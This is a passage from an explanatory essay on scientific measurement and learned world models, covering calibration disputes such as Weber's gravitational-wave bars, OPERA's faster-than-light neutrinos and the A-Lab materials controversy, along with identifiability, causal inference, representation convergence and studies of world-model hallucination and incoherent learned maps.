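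Franklin replied in 1994 that the pulses were only one of the physicists' good reasons for rejecting Weber's claim. Some critics had applied Weber's preferred analysis to their own data and still found nothing. A programming error had produced some of his coincidences. Weber had also reported coincidences between his detector and another group's detector in Rochester, New York, but because of a time-zone error, he had been comparing recordings made more than four hours apart.

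That last point is very damaging whatever one believes about gravitational waves, because if an analysis finds simultaneous signals in recordings that weren't simultaneous, the analysis is producing them. Collins is right that no single test forces a determined defender to give up, but physicists can rely instead on several tests that depend on different assumptions. In 2015, LIGO, a pair of much more sensitive detectors of a different design, recorded gravitational waves far too weak for Weber's bars to pick up.

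Collins is also right that scientists sometimes judge an instrument by whether it gives the result they expect. This is not always a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Thomas Kuhn's example of Dalton's law that elements combine in whole-number proportions. The law at first conflicted with some of the best measurements, and chemists improved their techniques by assuming that it was true. But a false expectation can guide such changes just as easily.

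### Neutrinos that arrived too early

By contrast, OPERA, a particle detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, gave a result that hardly anyone expected. It recorded neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, from a beam made at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva about 730 km away. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 milliseconds. In September 2011 the OPERA team reported that the neutrinos had arrived about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have, with an uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds. According to the theory of relativity, that should be impossible.

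Random error was unlikely to explain the result, because the team had recorded thousands of neutrinos. They repeated the measurement that autumn with much shorter bursts from CERN and got about 62 nanoseconds. So the measurement was precise, meaning that repeated results lay close together. But the repeat used the same clock and cables, so it could not reveal a fault in either.

An exploding star provided evidence against OPERA's result that neutrinos travel faster than light. In 1987, the star's neutrinos reached the Earth about three hours before its light. If they had been faster than light by the proportion that OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before it. This evidence was not decisive, because the star's neutrinos had much less energy than the ones OPERA measured.

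The team checked the timing system piece by piece and found that a fibre-optic cable carrying the time signal from a GPS receiver to the detector's main clock was not fully plugged in. The loose connection weakened the light, which delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds, so the clock ran late and recorded every neutrino as arriving too early. A second fault, in an oscillator, had a smaller effect in the opposite direction.

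Physicists used another detector in the same underground laboratory as an independent check on OPERA's clock. For years, particles produced by cosmic rays had occasionally crossed both detectors. Comparing the recorded times showed that OPERA's clock had been off by about 73 nanoseconds from 2008 until the end of 2011. With the faults corrected, the neutrinos were about 6.5 nanoseconds early, less than the uncertainty of the measurement. Other experiments at Gran Sasso timed neutrinos in 2012 and also found no sign that they were faster than light.

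The team could find the loose cable without knowing the speed of neutrinos, so their search escaped Collins's regress. But they searched so thoroughly because they found the result very hard to believe. If the same fault had shifted a surprising result to the expected value, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### The encoder is part of the instrument

In a learning system, the encoder is on the path from the world to a measurement outcome and does the job of a calibration function, so it needs calibrating too. Soler, Wieber and colleagues (2013), in *Calibration*, write that the outputs of an uncalibrated apparatus are only marks with no definite physical meaning. They also note that Franklin was willing to include computer analysis among the things that scientists calibrate. A latent state, for example, is a list of numbers without units, and nobody can convert it to degrees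 Celsius without first comparing it with known temperatures.

Those known temperatures come from somewhere, and the encoder inherits their errors. Suppose engineers train an encoder to estimate the air temperature in the cold store from camera images, and take the correct answers, or labels, from the drifted thermometer. Each label is

y = T − 1.5 + e,

where T is the true temperature and e is a random error that averages zero whatever the image shows. Training that minimises the squared error pushes the encoder towards the average label for each image x:

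E[y | x] = E[T | x] − 1.5.

With enough images the random errors cancel, but the 1.5 °C remains however many images there are.

Testing on more images would not reveal the problem if the same thermometer supplied their labels. The robot's camera and thermometer will also agree with each other, but because the camera's estimates came from the thermometer, their agreement is not the independent support that Franklin recommended. A second thermometer that works on a different principle would quickly expose the error.

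### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, made its own samples and interpreted its own measurements. Its robots mix powders, heat them and measure the products with X-rays, which scatter off the atoms in a crystal and form a pattern of peaks. This pattern is the indication, and the outcome is a claim about which compounds are in the sample and in what proportions. In November 2023, the team announced that the A-Lab had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted (Chemistry World, 2024).

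Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) explain the automated analysis in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. A neural network learns to recognise compounds from simulated X-ray patterns, 200 for each reference structure, with variations that imitate strained crystals, impurities and other imperfections. The team had no experimental patterns for the target compounds, so it simulated them from computed structures in the Materials Project database. A second program then adjusts a calculated pattern until it fits the measured one as closely as possible, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. If the target seems to make up more than half of the sample, the A-Lab stops looking for a better recipe.

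The reference structures are limited because the database gives every atom a definite place, while in many real crystals two metals share the same set of places at random. Chemists call this compositional disorder, and it is hard to compute.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the results. They looked most closely at 36 samples that the A-Lab paper classed as full successes, two of which had needed human help, and found at least one of four errors in 35 of them:

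- In 24 samples, the claimed compound was an ordered version of a known disordered one, with no evidence that the atoms were ordered.
- In 18, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one so badly that it proved nothing.
- In 8, the analysis had used a different structure from the one the team had predicted.
- In 3, the compound was correctly identified, but other chemists had already reported it.

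They concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

Some of the mistakes were visible in the readings. For a compound of magnesium, manganese, nickel and oxygen, one peak should be 59% as high as the tallest peak if the magnesium and nickel atoms are ordered, but only 33% if they are mixed. In the A-Lab's model, this peak was much higher than the measured one, which is evidence against the ordered structure. In other cases, X-rays could hardly have revealed the mistake. For example, the predicted pattern for a compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen is almost identical to that of a known disordered compound related to the pigment Naples yellow.

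Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they did not claim that their own fits were final. Their more general criticism, which doesn't depend on those fits, is that the A-Lab looked for evidence that the target was present without also checking whether known compounds could explain the pattern just as well.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had replied to early criticism in December 2023. He agreed that a human could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he also offered new evidence that the samples contained the right ingredients. This evidence doesn't address the most common error on Leeman's list, because the ordered and disordered versions of a compound have the same ingredients.

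In a formal *Author Correction* in 2026, the A-Lab team wrote that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title, originally *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, now has "inorganic" in place of "novel". The team removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, then re-analysed the remaining 40 reported successes by hand, and outside reviewers checked the work. The team confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive because X-rays alone could not distinguish the target from other known compounds. These 36 are not the same samples that Leeman and colleagues examined. The corrected success rate is 36 out of 57, or 63%.

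The correction withdraws the claim of novelty but still defends most of the identifications. Part of the remaining disagreement is about what the A-Lab was supposed to measure. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered target or a partly disordered version of it. A powder can therefore meet that standard even if Leeman and colleagues classify it as a long-known compound and both groups agree on what it contains.

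How the team checked the automated analysis may matter more than the 63% in judging whether to trust it. In the manual re-analysis, Szymanski and colleagues looked for known compounds that could account for the peaks and compared their fit with the target's. People had to make this comparison, which Leeman and colleagues had asked for.

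## How much of the world can be inferred from sensor readings?

Some pairs of compounds give almost the same X-ray pattern even on a machine that works perfectly, so calibration would not have settled every dispute over the A-Lab's samples. Even if every sensor works and nobody tampers with it, many facts about the world can't be inferred from the readings. More readings settle some of these, but others can't be inferred however long a system collects data.

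### What an alarm is worth

Suppose the cold store has a detector for leaks of refrigerant, the fluid that carries heat out of the room. It catches 99% of leaks and gives a false alarm in 2% of checks where there is no leak. Leaks are present in 1 check in 1,000. The detector sounds, and the manager wants to know how likely a leak is.

In 100,000 checks there will be about 100 leaks, and the detector will sound for 99 of them. It will also sound in 2% of the other 99,900 checks, which makes 1,998 false alarms. So only 99 of the 2,097 alarms come from leaks, or about 4.7%. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

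P(leak | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.047.

Using odds makes it easier to extend the calculation to a second detector. Before the alarm, the odds of a leak are 1 to 999. An alarm is 0.99/0.02 = 49.5 times as likely with a leak as without one, so it raises the odds to about 1 to 20. If a second detector also sounds, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, the odds rise by another factor of 49.5 and the probability of a leak reaches about 71%. But if both detectors have exactly the same errors, perhaps because the same cleaning fluid sets them both off, the second sounds whenever the first does, whether or not there is a leak, so its alarm adds no information.

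The figure of 1 in 1,000 does not come from the detector. In an old store where a leak is present at 1 check in 10, the same alarm would make a leak about 85% likely. A learned model picks up the base rate from its training data unless somebody corrects it, and that rate may differ from the real one. Because leaks are rare, engineers might stage some to get enough examples. If half of the recordings contain a leak, the model will learn to assign a 98% probability to a leak after an alarm, although at the real rate of 1 in 1,000 about 95% of alarms are false.

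### Places that look the same

A robot driving between rows of identical shelves has a different problem, which roboticists call perceptual aliasing. Two places produce the same reading, so the robot cannot tell from the reading alone which one it is in. Confusing two places can also ruin a plan. *Sparse Graphical Memory for Robust Planning* (2020) describes an agent that learned to navigate a 3D maze from images. It took two identical walls in distant parts of the maze to be close together and planned a route through a shortcut that did not exist, so its plan for reaching the goal was useless.

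When a sensor reading fits several places, remembering earlier readings often settles which one is right. In a corridor with five doors that are blue, red, blue, green and blue from left to right, a robot that sees a blue door could be in any of three places. If it moves one door to the right and sees red, it started at the far left. If it sees green, it started in the middle, and if it hits the end wall, it started at the far right. *Scaling Local Control to Large-Scale Topological Navigation* (2019) applies this idea to robots by matching a sequence of images instead of a single one, because two stretches of a route are much less likely to look alike than two single views.

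A model can also learn to make such distinctions without being given a map. *Space is a latent sequence* (2022) describes a type of model that keeps several internal states, called clones, for each observation. In the corridor, it would have three clones of "blue door". All three predict the same colour, but they differ in what comes next, and training gradually assigns each one to its own place. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) reports that a model using this method learned a map of 105 locations with only six tile colours, so each colour appeared at more than 17 locations on average. *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs for End-to-End Cognitive Map Learning from Image Sequences* (2026) extends the method to images. Each place showed a handwritten digit, with a different image of that digit on each visit. The model recovered maps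 with the same layout as the true ones, though the environments were small and artificial.

Memory cannot help if the two places also have identical surroundings. Suppose the warehouse has two floors with the same layout, colours and temperatures, and the robot starts without knowing which floor it is on. Any route would give the same readings on either floor, so however long the robot drives, it has no better than an even chance of identifying its floor correctly. It needs a way to reach the other floor, or a sensor for something that differs between them, such as a camera pointing out of a window.

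### Causes that no amount of data can separate

The two floors are a simple case of a general limit. Statisticians call a model identifiable if different versions of it always predict different data. In symbols, if θ stands for the model's unknown parameters and P_θ for the distribution of readings they predict, then

P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the example of a simulated coin. A computer draws a hidden number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The share of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads about 69% of the time, as does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4. Someone who sees only heads and tails can estimate the ratio as precisely as they like, but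 cannot learn the mean.

The same thing can happen with the causes behind sensor readings. Suppose two hidden causes, s₁ and s₂, make two thermometers in the cold store fluctuate. The causes are independent of each other, and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In one possible warehouse, each thermometer responds to its own cause:

x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = s₂.

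In another, both thermometers respond to both causes:

x₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and x₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

The second pair of equations rotates the causes by 45 degrees. The probability density of two independent standard Gaussians is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. If you plotted thousands of readings, they would form a round cloud, and a round cloud looks the same after you turn it. So the two warehouses produce exactly the same distribution of readings, as would a warehouse with any other angle of rotation.

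The warehouses still differ in ways that matter to the manager. Suppose s₁ is the effect of the loading door, and she seals the door permanently. In the first warehouse, one thermometer stops fluctuating and the other fluctuates as before. In the second, both keep fluctuating, but with half their former variance. A model trained on the old readings could predict them as well as possible and still be wrong about which warehouse produced them.

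This particular problem depends on the causes being Gaussian. If each cause were equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, the plot would be a square, and you could see whether it had been rotated. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses such differences. When the readings are weighted sums of independent causes, and at most one cause is Gaussian, ICA can recover the causes, apart from their order and scale.

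But a camera image is not a weighted sum of its causes. For example, moving a crate changes which parts of the wall the camera can see. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that such nonlinear mixtures always have infinitely many solutions if nothing restricts how the causes mix.

Hyvärinen and colleagues explain why with a construction that Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s. Take any two readings, x₁ and x₂, and pretend that x₁ is itself one of the hidden causes. For the other cause, compute how high x₂ ranks among all the values of x₂ that occur together with that x₁:

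z = P(X₂ < x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

A z of 0.9 means x₂ is higher than 90% of the values that accompany this x₁. These ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever x₁ is, so z is independent of x₁. Because x₁ and z together determine both readings, they pass every test for being the two independent causes of the data. The same construction works if you start from x₁ + 3x₂ or any other smooth mixture, so independence alone cannot identify the real causes.

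Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, applied this kind of argument to neural networks. A representation is disentangled if a change in one true factor, such as the position of an object, changes only one number in the representation. They proved that for any set of independent factors, infinitely many alternative sets could have produced the same data, and every factor in these alternatives depends on all the original ones. A network that perfectly separates either the original factors or an alternative set must mix up the other, and the data do not show which set is real.

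"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" reports training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets, and scoring how well each model separated the known factors behind the images. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. The method and the weight it gave to separation together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random numbers used in training. The paper found no reliable way to pick out the good models without knowing the true factors.

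The alternative factors in these results contain all the information in the original ones, so a model that mixes temperature with brightness still contains the temperature information. Given some images with known temperatures, it can learn to convert its numbers into temperatures. Without further assumptions, it cannot learn from the images alone which combination of its numbers is the temperature. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) also points out that the theorem does not account for any structure in real data, which may favour the right solution in practice.

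### What makes the causes recoverable

One useful kind of structure is time. Darmois's construction ignores the order of the readings, but sensors deliver them in sequence. If the door and the compressor are independent, the door's state now is also independent of the compressor's state a minute ago or an hour ago. Each delay adds a test that proposed causes must pass. In 2017, Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka proved that such tests are enough to identify the true causes if each cause depends strongly enough on its own past and meets some technical conditions.

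The method singles out each cause only up to an unknown stretching of its scale, and it does not determine the order of the causes or which direction is up. The result is something like a thermoscope, except that somebody would also have to find out whether a rising number means warming or cooling.

Recordings from several environments can also help. Suppose engineers record in many warehouses, label each recording with its warehouse, and find that the causes vary by different amounts in different places. A false set of causes that looks independent in one warehouse will usually not look independent in another. The basic proof that Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch needs more environments than causes, with enough variation between the environments. In the simplest models, the method recovers only the square of each cause. For temperature, that would show how far the warehouse is from its average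 but not whether it is above or below it.

An intervention creates a new environment on purpose. If an engineer switches the compressor on and off at random times, any lasting difference between the "on" and "off" readings must be due to the compressor.

*Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) describes the identifiability problem as resolved by extra information such as the environment labels. That is fair for worlds that meet the theorems' conditions, but a real warehouse may not meet them. For example, many of the proofs assume that the causes are independent, but a compressor works harder when the door is open.

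### Watching is different from doing

Staff at the cold store switch on a spare fan when the air gets too warm, so a running fan and warm air tend to occur together in the recordings. A model can use this pattern to predict correctly that the store is warmer than usual when the fan is running. But if the manager uses the model to predict what turning the fan on will do, the same pattern would lead it to predict, wrongly, that the fan will warm the milk.

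The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about the world into three levels. Seeing is about what we can infer about one fact from another, doing is about what would happen if somebody changed something, and imagining is about what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved that for almost every system of causes, even complete information at one level leaves some questions at the next level open. They call this the causal hierarchy theorem. "Almost every" means that a system picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

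They illustrate the difference between observing and intervening with a medical treatment. In both of the following worlds, half of the patients take a drug, and half of those who take it survive, as do half of those who don't.

- In world A, the drug has no effect on anyone.
- In world B, the drug makes no difference to the patients who take it. Of those who don't take it, half survive anyway and half die but would have survived with the drug.

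A hospital that only observes its patients would record the same data in both worlds, even though giving everyone the drug would leave survival at 50% in world A and raise it to 75% in world B.

An effect estimated from passive data can even have the wrong sign. In another of their examples, survival is 43 percentage points higher among patients who took a drug because doctors had chosen the patients it would help, but giving it to everyone would cut survival from 40% to 25%.

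A randomised trial would settle both cases, but not the third kind of question. Suppose that in world C, half of the patients survive only with the drug and the other half only without it. In a trial, survival will be 50% in both the treated and untreated groups, as in world A. If a patient took the drug and died, no trial could establish whether they would have died anyway, as in world A, or lived without the drug, as in world C.

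*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) estimates how much information passive data can leave out. In the family of systems it studies, a short description of fixed length can be enough to answer every question about what an observer will see, but the information needed to answer every question about interventions grows with the square of the number of variables, even after unlimited observation. These are worst cases, and the gap is probably smaller in most real systems.

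Bareinboim and colleagues also stress that their theorem does not rule out learning about causes from passive data. It means that you need some prior knowledge of how the system works. Suppose the manager knows that staff decide about the fan by looking at one thermometer, and that they sometimes forget for reasons that have nothing to do with the temperature. Then she can compare occasions when the thermometer showed the same value but the fan was on in one case and off in the other. In symbols, with x for the fan, y for the later temperature and z for the thermometer reading,

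P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

The left side of the formula is the distribution of y if somebody sets the fan to x, and the right side comes entirely from the recordings. But the formula is valid only if nothing else influences both the fan and the later temperature, and the recordings alone cannot establish this.

Most video is passive in this sense. Recordings that include a robot's actions are better, because they resemble experiments if the robot chose its actions at random or based only on what it recorded. If a human operator was steering and reacted to a noise that the microphones missed, the recordings have the same problem as passive video. A system that can act may be able to run the missing experiment itself.

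### Does agreement between models show that they are right?

Even if many wrong models of the world could fit the data in principle, capable systems may still learn the right one in practice. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument. It proposes that neural networks increasingly represent data in similar ways, even when they differ in design or in the kind of data they learned from, and that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's idea that we perceive shadows of an ideal reality. In this analogy, a photograph of a harbour and a written description of it are two shadows of the same harbour.

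Their evidence includes a survey of earlier comparisons and a test across kinds of data. As vision models and language models got larger, their judgements of which items are alike became more similar. You can measure this by taking 1,000 captioned photographs and, for each one, finding the ten others that the vision model places closest to it. You then find the ten captions that the language model places closest to that photograph's caption, and count how many items appear on both lists. By chance, the lists would share about 1% of their items. The growing similarity is surprising if you think of the networks as arbitrary curve-fitters, because nobody trained the vision model to agree with the language model.

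Some of the reported similarity came from how it was measured. With 100 images and two networks that describe each image with 1,000 numbers, you can nearly always find a linear conversion that turns one set of descriptions into the other exactly, even if the networks have learned nothing. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that such loose standards make convergence almost trivial, and that differently built models generally can't meet a standard that requires identical distances. The hypothesis is therefore neither true nor false until somebody specifies what counts as the same representation.

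Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested how much of the trend was real. They shuffled the pairing of items between two models, measured how similar the models still appeared, and used the result as a baseline. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the tendency for similarity to grow with model size largely disappeared against this baseline on three measures that compare the whole arrangement of the data, but survived on measures that compare only which items are close neighbours. So models do seem to converge, but on less than a complete common map of the data.

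*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On a scale where 1 means identical, untrained models scored 0.864 for similarity and trained ones only 0.612. The paper concludes that much of the similarity comes from the networks' shared design, and that the models agree in how they represent their inputs but not in how they reason. The comparison with untrained models is weaker evidence than it looks, because it relies on one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable. Still, it is a good reason to ask for the same comparison whenever somebody reports convergence.

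Even perfect convergence would not settle what the models' states mean. If Harnad's horse detector also responds to donkeys at dusk, its state might mean "horse" and sometimes be false, or it might mean "horse, or donkey at dusk" and always be true. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that comparing patterns of similarity can't decide between these readings, because two networks with the same detector would agree completely on either one. It suggests a more cautious version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on the structure that generates their observations. This version is about what the models have observed, which may be a small and biased part of the world.

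As with the two leak detectors, agreement between models is strong evidence of truth only if they would be much less likely to agree when they are wrong. Two language models trained on much the same web pages tend to share mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence. Agreement between a language model and a vision model is better evidence, because a common error in writing need not show up in photographs. But people chose what to photograph as well as what to write about, so the two models' errors are not fully independent. Two models can also agree on which things are alike and both be wrong about a particular fact.

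There is less evidence about world models. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) aims to test whether models that predict the results of actions also converge, and describes the question as largely unexplored. A useful test would include a known error in the training data, such as the drifted thermometer's, to see whether the models converge on the error too.

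## What do world models trained on sensor data get wrong?

To count a world model's errors, researchers need to know the truth independently of the model. In a real cold store, this would take an accurate thermometer on every shelf. A simulator needs no extra measurements, because the program that draws the images also holds the exact state of everything in them. Experimenters can also run it again with different actions. Much of the controlled evidence therefore comes from simulated worlds.

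### Hallucination with perfect sensors

Hansen and Wang collected 65,600 recordings from 210 simulated tasks, including walking robots, robot arms that move objects, mazes and Atari games. The recordings total 427 hours of video and include the action the robot or player took at each step. Hansen and Wang trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and held back the other 10.

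Their model has a decoder as well as an encoder and a transition model, so it can turn its predicted latent states back into images. Hansen and Wang call an output a hallucination if it looks plausible but does not match what the simulator does. They distinguish three kinds:

- **Perceptual hallucination** happens before the model predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, the encoder and decoder may put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data.
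- **Action-marginalised hallucination** means that the prediction hardly depends on the action. To detect it, Hansen and Wang shuffled the actions among recordings. If the prediction error rose by less than 10%, they counted the model as ignoring them.
- **Scene-diverging hallucination** develops over several steps of prediction, when the model predicts something impossible. In the game Pong, for example, a ball that has left the court jumps back into play.

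The maze error does the most damage because every later step starts from a false belief about the present. A planner would look for a route around nonexistent walls and ignore the real ones.

The model's errors were much larger on the ten unseen tasks. Hansen and Wang measured image quality in decibels, on a scale where a drop of 10 means the squared error is ten times as large. The encoder and decoder reproduced images at 38.3 decibels on ten familiar tasks but only 17.3 on the unseen ones, so the squared error was more than a hundred times as large. The model's predictions of what would happen next were about 12 decibels worse than repeating the last frame.

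Four encoders that others had trained on far larger collections of images had almost no such drop. The best of them scored 36.5 on the tasks in the training data of Hansen and Wang's model and 36.6 on the tasks outside it. This is good evidence that the maze error came from training on too narrow a range of images, though reproducing an image is much easier than predicting the next one.

### Warning signals

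A planner would be safer if it could tell when not to trust a prediction. Hansen and Wang tested three signals that anyone can compute while the model is running, without knowing the truth. One takes the predicted latent state ẑ, decodes it into an image, encodes that image again and measures how far the result has moved:

u = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖.

If the predicted image contains something the encoder cannot represent properly, such as an invented object, the state will change when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The other two signals rely on how the model makes each prediction, which is by refining random noise in steps. Flow instability measures how much the prediction is still changing in the later steps. Inter-seed variance measures how much the predictions differ when the model starts from different noise. Busy scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divided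 each one by the amount of motion.

On about 9,000 sequences that the model had not trained on, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with prediction quality, so a higher signal tended to go with a worse prediction. A correlation of −1 would mean that the signal ranked the sequences perfectly by prediction quality.

In a second test, Hansen and Wang checked how well each signal separates tasks where the predictions diverged from tasks where they didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The signals scored between 0.92 and 0.94, but the amount of motion alone scored 0.93. So for this kind of failure, the signals add little to the fact that busy scenes are hard to predict. They were more useful for detecting ignored actions, where they scored 0.87 to 0.89 and motion scored 0.80.

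All three signals also measure how consistent the model's predictions are with one another. A cold-store model trained on the drifted thermometer would predict much the same reading whatever noise it started from, so the signals would stay low even though the reading was wrong. They can help detect unfamiliar situations, but not errors the model learned from its training data.

Hansen and Wang's experiment could not have included such a case, because a simulated camera has no noise, dirt or drift. They list sensor noise, partly hidden scenes and much larger models as open questions. Their results cover errors that occur even with flawless sensors. A model that learns from real sensors can make all of these errors and also inherit the sensors' own.

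### What kind of experience helps?

Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination is mainly a problem of coverage, meaning how well the training data represent the situations and actions the model will meet. In their recordings, the 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%. When they continued training but drew data equally from every task, the model's predictions improved by 0.88 decibels without any new data.

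For the unseen tasks, Hansen and Wang collected 50 new recordings per task from each of five sources. An idle controller did nothing, and a random one moved at random. A curious controller used the world model to choose the actions with the highest round-trip signal, which gathered data where the model was likely to fail. Expert controllers had already learned to do the tasks well, and people played with a keyboard. Hansen and Wang then trained the model further on each set of recordings and used it to plan actions in the simulator.

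| New data | Image quality (dB) | Prediction compared with repeating the last frame (dB) | Score when planning (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Idle | 34.7 | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random | 35.8 | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Curious | 36.1 | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert | 35.9 | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human | 37.1 | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All five | 37.9 | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Even the idle recordings repaired most of the damage to the images, because the encoder only had to see the new mazes. They improved prediction much less, because a recording in which nobody acts doesn't show what actions do. The curious controller reached about 90% of the planning score achieved with expert or human data, although nobody had shown it how to do the tasks.

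With no new data, the model's predictions were worse than a frozen picture, yet it scored 0.276 on planning. After training on idle or random data, it predicted far better but scored lower. Part of the reason may be that the planner starts its search from actions proposed by another part of the system, which learns to copy recorded behaviour. If the recordings are idle, that part will propose doing nothing.

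The scores are also rough, because they come from three attempts per task. On ten familiar tasks, the combined data gave a score of 0.308, while human play alone gave 0.384. The difference may be due to imprecise scores, or more data may not always help.

The comparison also depends on which recordings the model is tested on. Half of the test recordings in the table came from experts and half from people. When Hansen and Wang used only the human half, the model trained on expert data beat the frozen picture by 3.0 decibels, the one trained on random actions by 3.6 and the one trained on human play by 5.6. An expert makes few mistakes, so its recordings show little of what happens after one. If the warehouse manager trains a robot only on recordings of careful staff, it may be unable to predict what happens when someone leaves the door open all night.

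### A good navigator with a bad map

Hansen and Wang's model was wrong most often where it had little data, and its predictions there were visibly poor. A model can also predict almost perfectly and still represent the world incorrectly, as *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed with the streets of Manhattan.

Researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, on directions for taxi journeys. Each sequence gave a start, a destination and the compass direction of every move. The directions aren't sensor readings, but they have the advantage of a known true map, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. A model trained on shortest routes chose a legal turn almost every time. It found the shortest route for 97% of journeys it hadn't seen before.

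Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the model was using anything like a map. When two routes lead to the same intersection and the destination is the same, the driver has the same options from there. The model treated such pairs of routes alike in only about 10% of cases. It also often failed to distinguish routes that led to different places, which a faithful model in Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's sense would never do.

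When researchers drew the map that best fitted a model's routes, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To test whether the model could have had the right map and made occasional mistakes, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate and drew the map again. This map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

The faulty map led to failures once there were detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns proposed by the shortest-route model with other legal turns, the share of journeys it completed properly fell from 99% to about two-thirds. When they replaced 10% of the turns, it completed fewer than one in ten journeys properly.

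Checking one move at a time had hidden all this, and Vafa and colleagues explain why with a version of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full, and any column with room is a legal move. If the board is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. It scores almost perfectly because the test rarely requires knowledge of the board.

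Coverage made a large difference here too. One model was trained on random wanderings through Manhattan, so its data included what happens when a driver goes the wrong way. It passed the same-intersection test about half of the time, distinguished between different places almost perfectly, and still completed more than 90% of journeys when half of its turns were replaced. It was larger than the shortest-route model and had about 30 times as many training sequences, but size and quantity probably don't explain its success. A third model of the same size, trained on slightly varied shortest routes, did no better on the map tests than the shortest-route model, despite having about ten times as many sequences.

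### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked a similar question about physics. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun,

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also explains tides and falling apples, about which Kepler's ellipses say nothing.

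The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, using only a small share of the correct answers. It predicted the forces badly, although a model that had organised its data around masses and distances should need few examples to get the rest right.

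The researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers to find what law the model's answers followed. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a comparison model, the search found Newton's law every time.

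Part of this test may be too hard, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit. The sun pulls harder on a heavier planet, but the planet is also harder to move in the same proportion. No model could therefore learn much about the planet's mass, m₁, from the recorded positions, which is the identifiability problem again. But the distance to the sun can be calculated directly from the positions, and the model got that part of the law wrong as well.

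In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues trained models on the board game Othello and then taught them to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the real one. This suggests that the models had kept about as much of the board as they needed to find legal moves, which were what training had rewarded.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied that design choices caused the failure. The earlier model divided each coordinate of a planet's position into 7,000 intervals and started with unrelated lists of numbers for neighbouring intervals, so it initially had no information that interval 3,500 lies next to interval 3,501. Even after training on 20 billion items of data, it had not fully learned which positions were close together. A network can hardly learn a force that depends on distance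 if it can't measure distance well.

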